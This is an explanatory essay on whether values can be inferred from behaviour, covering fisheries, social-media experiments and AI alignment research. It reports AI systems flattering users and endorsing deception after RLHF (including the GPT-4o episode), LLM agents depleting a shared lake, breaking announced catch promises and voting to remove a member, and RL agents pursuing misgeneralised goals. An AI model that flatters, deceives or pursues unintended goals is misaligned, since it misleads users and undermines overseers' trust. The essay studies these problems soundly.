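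### The same owners under a different rule

Suppose the government now issues 20 boat permits and divides them equally among the nine owners, who share boats where necessary. The stock rises to 600 tonnes, and each owner earns 8.9. None of them cares more about fish or less about money than before. Each would still gain about 3.4 tonnes a year by secretly sending out one more boat, so the permits work only if someone checks the harbour for extra boats.

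If a group's values were whatever its members' behaviour tended to bring about, the owners would have switched overnight from valuing a depleted sea to valuing a healthy one, just because a law came into force. A defender of the steering account could correctly reply that the fleet and the government together form a new system with a new target, but a new target for the whole system gives us no reason to think that the owners' values have changed.

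Actual fisheries also seem to depend heavily on rules. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, classes 37.6% of fish stocks as overfished in its latest report. The share at sustainable levels fell to 62.4%, from 64.5% in the previous assessment. MSC (2026), which certifies fisheries as sustainable, notes that the FAO report uses a new method and covers more stocks, so these changes may explain some of the decline.

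Sustainable stocks make up a larger share when measured by volume, supplying 72.6% of the assessed catch. The FAO attributes this to better management of large, productive stocks. Manuel Barange, speaking for the FAO in Mongabay's report, calls insufficient management a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

In a summary of the FAO's 2025 review, Miyuki Iiyama reports that 87.0% of tuna and tuna-like stocks were sustainable in 2021, and that these supplied 99.3% of landings. The Macmillan textbook, by contrast, assumes that tuna are being fished to extinction. The high share of sustainable stocks is largely due to management plans that fishing countries carry out through regional organisations. It would be strange to explain it by supposing that tuna crews want healthy seas more than other crews do.

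A popular kind of rule is the *catch share*, which gives each fisher or group a fixed share of a total quota. Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham, in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), looked at 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its historical peak. In 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

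Governments don't assign catch shares at random, though, and the fisheries that got them may have had better science or stricter policing anyway. A low catch can also be the result of a strict quota that is working, rather than a shortage of fish.

Later studies had more mixed results. Timothy Essington (2010) examined 15 catch-share programmes in North America and found that the average level of most ecological indicators hadn't changed, although fishers threw fewer fish back. The indicators also varied less from year to year.

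Michael Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) compared 345 stocks around the world. They found overexploitation in 9% of stocks with catch shares, in 13% of those with only a quota for the whole fleet, and in 41% of those where managers limited fishing effort, for example by restricting days at sea. Here, most of the benefit seems to come from capping the total catch, and less from dividing it into shares. This fits the model, in which shorter seasons lead owners to buy more boats. But effort limits may also be more common in regions where management is weak in other ways, and regional differences mattered more than anything else the study measured.

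Fishers sometimes write the rules themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. After roughly ten years of trial and error, their cooperative settled on a system in which the fishers draw lots every September for named sites, spaced so that no net blocks another. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots as the fish migrate. The fishers do most of the policing, because anyone at the wrong site is taking someone else's turn.

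Alanya's rules assign fishing spots but don't limit the total catch, so the case is better evidence that fishers can end a costly conflict than that they can save a declining stock. Ostrom also describes Turkish fisheries in Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir where fishers failed to organise themselves.

None of this research measured what fishers want, so it can't prove that their desires stayed the same when the rules changed. Ostrom's cases suggest that following a fair rule for years can make people care about it. But we don't need differences in desire to explain why some seas are healthier than others.

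### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

Fishery data show results but not what each person would have preferred. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured both in an experiment on social media, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked what people wanted *everyone* to do, whereas the phone users who set limits for themselves in Allcott and colleagues' experiment wanted to change their own behaviour.

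They recruited more than 1,000 students at American colleges and offered them money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure that rewards people for stating their true price. They also promised to carry out a large-scale deactivation at each student's university if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. The table gives the average answers of each platform's users.

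| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student, while everyone else carries on | Wants $59 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when all other participants are also being paid to deactivate | Wants $40 | Wants $36 |
| All participants at once, including the student | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

By the usual measure, in the first row, 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefit from their platform. If the alternative is everybody leaving, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users are worse off because their platform exists. Students without an account would pay more than users would to have others deactivate, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The most common reason users gave Bursztyn and colleagues for staying was fear of missing out.

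The nine owners would answer similarly. With 36 boats at sea, each would want 3.2 tonnes a year in return for being the only one to stop fishing. Yet each would pay up to 5.7 tonnes a year to have the whole fleet cut to 20 boats, because that would raise their own profit from 3.2 to 8.9 tonnes.

This trap doesn't depend on temptation. A student who never scrolls longer than planned may still keep an account because all their friends have one. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that people choosing to use a product doesn't show that it makes them better off, although the standard argument from revealed preference assumes it does.

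Students may have used the experiment to express dislike of technology companies, or of people who stare at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, and users wanted to be paid for everyone's deactivation as well as their own. This makes a general hostility to apps an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that some students think TikTok in particular is bad for other people and would pay to protect them. Students also put the chance that the large-scale Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%, though those who thought it more likely favoured it even more strongly. The published version, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), keeps the main conclusion that active users of a platform can prefer it not to exist.

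### What each choice does reveal

A defender of revealed preference can accept all of this. The student's and the owners' choices were consistent. Like the rioter who could choose only whether to take part, they chose from the options available, given what other people were doing.

With 32 other boats at sea, the stock would be 360 tonnes if the ninth owner stayed at home and 280 if they ran 4 boats. Running 4 shows that the owner prefers a profit of 3.2 with a stock of 280 tonnes to no profit with a stock of 360. It doesn't show whether they prefer a stock of 280 to one of 600, because no choice of theirs could have produced 600.

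Bursztyn and colleagues found out what students thought of a world without TikTok by offering them that option with real money at stake. Their experiment therefore supports the careful use of revealed preference, though it counts against careless use.

A defender of the steering account can make a similar adjustment by asking what each person would bring about if they controlled everybody's choices. An owner who controlled the whole sea and had to share the profit equally would choose 20 boats. But nobody can observe an owner with that much control, and someone who gained it might stop sharing. The observer therefore needs a theory of what the owner wants, which again brings the steering account close to the desire account.

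Fishers also go to meetings, vote for quotas, report poachers and keep to rules when nobody is looking. The Alanya fishers spent ten years working out who should set nets where, and that work is as much a part of their behaviour as catching fish. An observer who included it would see people steering away from the conflict that their fishing had caused.

An owner's absence from a meeting about quotas is weak evidence that they are happy with a depleted sea. Campaigning for a quota takes time, and if the campaign succeeds, the owners who stayed at home benefit just as much. An owner who wants a quota may therefore leave the work to others, so making the rule is a collective-action problem of its own.

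### When a group has aims of its own

Some groups do seem to have values in more than an as-if sense. A company can adopt a plan, gather information about how it is going and change course, even if its entire staff is replaced in the meantime. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosopher Philip Pettit and Christian List, who with Dietrich defended the reality of individual preferences, argue that such groups are agents. On their view, an agent represents how things are and how they should be, and can act to bring the first into line with the second. An organisation can do this through its procedures, without a mysterious group mind.

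Their argument relies partly on the fact that a group's judgements can't always follow those of its members. Suppose three members of a fishing cooperative have to decide whether to close the season.

| Member | Is the stock low? | Should a low stock close the season? | Should the season close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomas | Yes | No | No |
| Karim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

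Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. If the cooperative wants a policy it can defend, it has to overrule a majority on at least one question. For example, if it votes on the first two questions and accepts what follows, it closes the season even though two of its three members oppose closing it. List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all members equally, treats every question in the same way, and allows members to hold any consistent set of views.

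If a cooperative closes the season whenever the stock is low, and finds new ways to enforce the closure when boats slip out at night, it is steering toward a healthy fishery. It seems fair to count a healthy fishery among the cooperative's values. But it would be a mistake to attribute that value to Tomas, who thinks a low stock is no reason to stop fishing, or to Karim, who thinks there are plenty of fish.

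The nine owners in the model are not a group agent, and an observer could find this out by giving them information. A cooperative that ran all 36 boats and learned that running only 20 would raise its yearly profit from 28.8 tonnes to 80 would sell the other 16. The separate owners may already know this, but they keep all 36 because they have no procedure through which that knowledge could change what they do together.

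Many cases lie in between. The countries that fish for tuna have conflicting interests and don't always keep their agreements, but their regional organisations assess stocks and set and revise catch limits. To that extent, these organisations may value a lasting supply of tuna, whatever the skippers care about. No organisation has comparable control over most other sea fish, so when someone asks whether humanity values preserving or exhausting them, there may be no group agent that holds either value.

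## What an AI should be built to serve

The designers of an AI fishing assistant have to choose an *alignment target* even if philosophers haven't decided whether a village has values of its own. An alignment target is whatever designers try to align the system with, such as its user's instructions, choices or considered values. Behaviour is a natural place to start, because people produce a lot of it and don't have to put their values into words.

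### Behaviour as evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, proposes three principles for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

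Russell distinguishes preferences from behaviour. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, he played some moves that guaranteed his defeat. Russell points out that a machine would be wrong to conclude that Lee wanted to lose, because he wanted to win but couldn't see far enough ahead.

An assistant aligned with behaviour itself would track how often the brother who never quits buys cigarettes, and order more before he runs out. An assistant built on Russell's principles would treat the purchases as evidence of what he wants, along with his failed attempts to stop, what he tells his doctor, and whether he would sign a contract that penalises him for smoking. It might conclude that he wants help to quit, or it might stay unsure and ask him.

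Uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant is considering whether to cancel its user's regular order. It thinks there is a 70% chance that cancelling would be worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. If it cancels without asking, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it asks first and the user knows what they want, they will agree only in the good case, so the expected value is 7. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) uses this reasoning to show why an uncertain machine could have an incentive to let a person switch it off.

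The incentive depends on how much the machine trusts the person's answer. If the assistant thinks the brother gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, and it would do better to go ahead without asking. So a machine that sees its user as an addict with poor judgement may have less reason to defer to him than one that sees him as rational.

The uncertainty can also disappear for bad reasons. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that the brother wants to smoke and that he wants to quit. It assumes that a man who wants to smoke buys cigarettes on 90% of days and a man who wants to quit buys them on 50%. After ten straight days of purchases, the odds that he wants to smoke are (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. But if addiction makes men who want to quit buy on 90% of days too, the purchases aren't evidence either way and the odds should still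 be even. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved, the assistant can't work out from the behaviour which of these assumptions to make.

### Gabriel's objections

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel objects to making revealed preferences the alignment target. He grants that the data are available, that economists have long studied the method, and that a machine that watches people can react to new situations without waiting for instructions. But people reveal preferences only about the choices they actually face, so a record of ordinary days gives little evidence of what they would want in an emergency, when knowing this might matter most.

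His deeper objection is that it isn't clear why a machine should follow revealed preferences at all. People choose things that harm them because they are badly informed, addicted or give too much weight to the present. They have preferences about how other people should live, such as whom their neighbours may sleep with, and some simply want others to suffer. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want little, and a machine that served such people's choices would help to keep them deprived. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how a life of misfortune can reconcile people to deprivation.

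Russell can answer part of this. If the smoker's purchases are only evidence of what he wants, the machine can discount them once it accounts for addiction. Russell also accepts that designers would have to step in where people enjoy the suffering of others. Adapted preferences are harder for him to handle, because a fisher whose family has always been poor may sincerely want no more than a slightly better net. Even a machine that correctly accounted for his biases when inferring this desire would give him only the net.

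Gabriel argues that correcting preferences for errors doesn't fully solve these problems. A machine could serve what its user would want if he were rational and informed, but it couldn't learn what that is from observation alone, and a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt himself or someone else. Having a machine learn from good examples doesn't avoid the question either, because somebody has to choose whose conduct counts as good. Gabriel concludes that designers need principles and, because people reasonably disagree about morality, should look for a fair way to choose them rather than for the one true moral theory.

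### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies have already tried something close to alignment with choices. Their ranking systems predict which posts each user will click, like or reply to and put those at the top of the feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's system using posts collected in February 2023 from the feeds of about 800 American users. They compared the posts that the algorithm put first with the most recent posts from accounts each user followed, and asked the users about both.

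Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, against 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side. Across all topics, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but they didn't prefer its political posts to the chronological ones. So the algorithm did badly on politics in particular, where people react to things they would rather not see.

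Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the posts by how much each user said they wanted to see them. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it also tended to favour posts from the user's own side, and the researchers warn that such a feed could reinforce echo chambers. A user who asks for less hostility may also be unintentionally asking to hear less from people who disagree with them. Nobody used the re-ranked feed for any length of time, so the audit can't show whether people would have kept using it or how it would have affected their opinions.

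### Chatbots that learn to flatter

Developers of chatbots use raters' choices between pairs of replies, in a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The reward function they fit to these choices, or *reward model*, gives each reply a score r. The standard formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the noisy-choice model again, with β set to 1. When the developers train the chatbot for high scores, they usually penalize it for writing too differently from how it did before.

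A small majority of raters can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a frank one. The scores of the two replies then differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If the chatbot at first gave the two replies equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under this training gives the flattering reply exp(0.41/0.1) times as often, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot would then give the frank reply less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred it. Real training stops short of this optimum and combines many signals, but the direction is the same.

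OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, fed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

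OpenAI also reported that the update's automated tests looked good and that users in a limited trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, following the users' choices over the testers' considered judgement. It later called the release the wrong decision.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

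In experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training the chatbot on these ratings would therefore make it more flattering. The experiments measured intentions shortly after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. They also don't show that the participants were wrong in every quarrel, although people who hear only agreement have little chance of finding out whether they are wrong.

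These participants might not take back their ratings if they knew all this. Someone who has just fought with a friend may want comfort more than accuracy and be happy with the exchange. But the friend doesn't get an apology and had no say in the exchange.

### Nine loyal assistants

Russell describes an assistant that serves its owner too well. Harriet has forgotten that her wedding anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the Secretary-General, so her robot interferes with his plane to make him late. In another scene, a robot that weighs everybody's preferences equally won't cook Harriet's dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and few people would buy such a robot.

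Loyal assistants would not solve the fishers' problem. If each of the nine owners had an assistant that understood the fishery perfectly and worked only to increase its owner's profit, each assistant would recommend 4 boats, and the fish stock would be as depleted as before. Assistants could even make things worse by being useful. If they halved the cost of running a boat, the owners would run 40.5 boats in total instead of 36, and the stock would fall from 280 tonnes to 190.

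Korinek and Balwit (2022) name the two standards in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. Only social alignment accounts for *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated.

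They illustrate the distinction with two invented developers. Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias. He leaves race out of the data, but the program infers it from names and addresses, which is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommender that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible. He learns that it increases political polarisation and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wanted.

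The operator here is whoever creates and controls the system. A person scrolling through Mark's network isn't its operator, so harm to that person's judgement need not count as a failure of direct alignment. Most people who use a chatbot aren't its operators either, so an assistant can be directly aligned with the company that runs it and still serve its user badly.

For Korinek and Balwit, a socially aligned system must not go against the rankings that society agrees on. Most people agree, for example, that saving lives is good and that discriminating against minorities is bad. Korinek and Balwit admit that society has no complete ranking, because people disagree and because Kenneth Arrow proved that no acceptable voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a consistent social one. On questions where society doesn't agree, a system may have no social preference to follow.

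A system can also be aligned with one group at another's expense. If the nine owners' assistants agreed among themselves to sell fewer fish at a higher price, they would serve the owners as a group but not their customers.

Much of social alignment may not require changing the machines. Korinek and Balwit list social norms, laws, taxes and subsidies among the remedies, and recommend taxes where an activity does harm but a ban would be excessive. In the fishery, when 20 boats are at sea, an owner's extra boat reduces the other eight owners' profit by about 3.6 tonnes of fish a year. If the government taxed each boat by that amount, nine selfish assistants would recommend 20 boats in total. The government would still have to set the right tax and stop the assistants from finding ways around it.

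### Language models that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in GovSim, a simulated fishery where five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The lake refills every month if each agent takes 10 tonnes, but empties at once if each takes 20. A run succeeds if the stock lasts for 12 months.

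Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, while most of the smaller models never did. When the agents could talk, they overused the resource 21% less. One greedy newcomer in a group of four GPT-4o agents cut the success rate to 33.3%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery part with three runs per setting and added newer models. It also repeated a test in which the agents see one extra sentence saying that there will be fewer fish next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The table combines the original success rates with those from the replication.

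| Model | Original success rate, all three problems | Replication: months the fishery lasted | Replication with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 1 | 6.7 |

The two sets of results are compatible, because the models did better at fishing than at the other problems. Piatti and colleagues present the extra sentence as a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. But it also tells the agents the safe limit, which they would otherwise have to work out. Its success suggests that many of the early models emptied the lake because they failed to foresee the result, although an observer who judged them by the empty lake would have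 called them greedy.

How the problem is described also affects whether models cooperate. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics the same but replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates have to clear away. Nearly all the models that had failed at fishing then cooperated for most or all of the year, and some discussed a rota.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests a version of the game in which agents can propose laws as short computer programs, and any law that wins a majority takes effect automatically. Rehm used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Every agent needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. With a healthy lake, every agent survived all 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs where groups could make them. This is promising, but Rehm made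 six such comparisons, and after correcting for that, the difference could be due to chance. The 52.5% can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 53.3% because the games have different rules.

Laws did little when the lake declined. If it can yield only 28 units a round and five agents need 35, someone has to go without. Only 2.5% of the groups with laws then avoided starvation. When groups started with 100 units in a common treasury, 27.5% did, mostly because the agents voted to share the reserve. Real fishers, too, may find a quota much easier to accept if somebody pays them while the stock recovers.

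Agents that talk to each other may also break their word, though not always for selfish reasons. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents announce their catches before they fish. In one reported case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 selfishly took 5 fish after announcing that it would take none, reasoning that this would still leave the lake safe. In another, it announced 2 and took none, because it feared that the others might take more than they had announced.

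None of these agents works for anybody. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of nine loyal assistants in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for several games, including one about a shared resource. Half of the instructions told the model to be selfish or something similar, and the other half told it to be altruistic or something close to that. The strategies then played each other without communicating. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user tended to switch to another user's combination of model and instruction if it had earned more than their own.

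In groups of 4, users got 91% of the best possible total from the shared resource, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible. In groups of 64, they got 15%, and four in five were using selfish instructions. Even groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's cooperative strategies reached only about 50%. Real users might stay loyal to a product or care about more than their own payoff, so Willis and colleagues don't offer these figures as forecasts. They do mention a real case in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting sites and knocked them offline.

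Larger groups fail here for much the same reason that larger fleets do. This result gives a reason to want rules that cover all assistants, even if developers could make them serve their users' considered values perfectly.

### Norms that suit the role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its social role, as a good doctor or accountant does, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system, they add, should negotiate those norms. They argue that people often construct their preferences on the spot from reasons and values, and that those preferences change over time and conflict from one setting to another. In their view, a single reward function can't capture this, except in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

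How an AI should treat the smoker would depend on what the AI is for. An online grocer's assistant could sell him cigarettes, as any shopkeeper would, but it shouldn't offer him discounts on them once he has asked it not to. A health coach that didn't bring up smoking would be failing at its job. Neither system has to find out what he values most deep down, which is a great advantage if there is no fact about what that is.

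A fisher's assistant could follow a norm like the one for accountants, who try to save their clients money but won't falsify tax returns. It would look for the best fishing its owner can legally do, refuse to hide a tenth boat from the harbour inspector, and report catches honestly to the cooperative.

The main objection is that this target is only as good as the norms. Until a village has a quota, a good navigator is one who finds fish, and an assistant that met that standard would contribute to overfishing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people should agree on better norms, but reaching agreement is the fishers' original problem, and the Alanya fishers needed about ten years to settle on their norms.

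Having AI agents negotiate for people could be faster, but it isn't clear what their agreement would be worth. When Rehm had models vote on a law that removed a member of the group, the models passed it 8% of the time if the ballot named the victim and 55% of the time if the removal would happen in a later round. An agreement that depends so much on the ballot's wording is a weak basis for a norm.

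### Values that institutions can read

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They describe how a value gets lost as it passes up through an organisation. A user wants meaningful connection with friends, but the recommender records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each level may do its job well and still serve something the user never wanted.

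Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how people represent values. A preference ranking records an addiction and a commitment in the same way. Plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful, leaves open what helping means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They propose *thick models of value*, which set out what can count as a value and how it connects to reasons, situations and other values, without specifying which values people should hold.

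Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, used a chatbot to interview Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked people what they would pay attention to in making a good choice. Someone who began by quoting the Bible against abortion might end up saying that the girl should be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

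A system that used such a model could separate the brother's craving from his wish to be healthy and share only the wish with the shops, insurers and clinics that deal with him. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay companies according to how much they improve the customers' lives. A seller of nicotine patches might earn a lot this way, but a cigarette company wouldn't.

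But somebody has to decide what goes through the filter. If the brother likes to share a cigarette with his father, the model could record this as a habit, a pleasure or part of how he loves his father, and the clinic would treat him differently in each case. Edelman and colleagues say that they restrict only the form of values, not their content. It is hard to see how they could distinguish an addiction from a value without judging which things are worth wanting. They also acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

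In the fishers' case, such a model could record that everyone values a healthy sea, for the cooperative, the fish market and the ministry to use. This would help if the fishers didn't know they agreed. It wouldn't be enough alone, since nine owners who would all rather close the fishery can still keep 27 boats at sea. The benefit would come from what the institutions did with the information, such as setting a quota that the fishers regard as their own and paying someone to enforce it.

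### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a more ambitious target. An AI that served it would probably help both brothers stop smoking. It would probably propose a quota for the fishers, because the nine owners would agree on one however long they thought about it. If they still disagreed about who should give up the most boats, it would leave that decision to them.

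Nobody knows how to do the extrapolation or how to check it. The flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could compare their chatbot's answers with a friend's opinion. But if an AI told a fisher that he would give up his boat after thirty years of reflection, he would have nothing to compare this with, so he couldn't tell whether the AI was mistaken or whether its developers had trained it to say what he, or they, wanted to hear.

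## Telling what an AI system values from what it does

The behaviour, desire and endorsement accounts suggest different ways to find out what an AI system values. Researchers can observe what it tends to bring about, look inside it for states that work like wants, or ask it what it endorses. They have tried all three, and the results often conflict.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places,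 the agents still played skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" called for the same moves, so nobody could have told the two goals apart by watching the agent. This resembles the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, except that the designers already knew the reward function because they had written it.

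Agents went for the coin much more often if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

"Go to the end" was also ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

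In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In training, the target had always been both yellow and a diagonal line, so the agent's behaviour before this test gave no evidence of whether it was pursuing the colour or the shape.

### How much a goal helps prediction

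*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It is how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. An observer wants to test the idea that the mouse is after the cheese, so they assign a utility of 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. This doesn't tell them how good the mouse is at getting what it wants, so they use the noisy-choice model and pick the β that predicts the mouse best. With a β of 0.69, the odds that the mouse goes toward the cheese are exp(2 × 0.69), or 4 to 1, which matches the 80%. ("Maximum entropy" means that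 the model makes the mouse's behaviour as random as it can be, given how often the mouse succeeds.)

The observer's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Someone who expected random moves would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would have 0.

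Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β then halves. An agent scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign.

The coin agent shows how the measure depends on which goals an observer tests. In a simplified version, the agent makes one choice between left and right and always goes right. The coin is always on the right during training, and afterwards it is equally likely to be on either side.

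| Goal the observer tests | Score during training | Score after the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An observer who tested only whether the coin was the agent's goal would be sure that it was during training and later conclude that the agent had no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

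Observers can also search through many possible goals and report the highest goal-directedness score, but they still have to decide what the goals can be about. If goals can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

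The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can also differ from the one it learned from. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for the real reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to succeed. A search over other goals still found one with a high score. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so it behaved as if it cared only about those. Someone who followed Dennett would have to say that the agent really wanted this narrower goal, or test the agent in places where other rewarded squares were nearer.

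### Choices between imagined outcomes

Researchers have mostly asked language models about the world outside the conversation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to say which they would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

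They then looked for a utility function that could explain these probabilities. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model chooses x about 84% of the time.

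The larger models chose consistently. For the largest, choices between pairs of three outcomes formed a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a model answering at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

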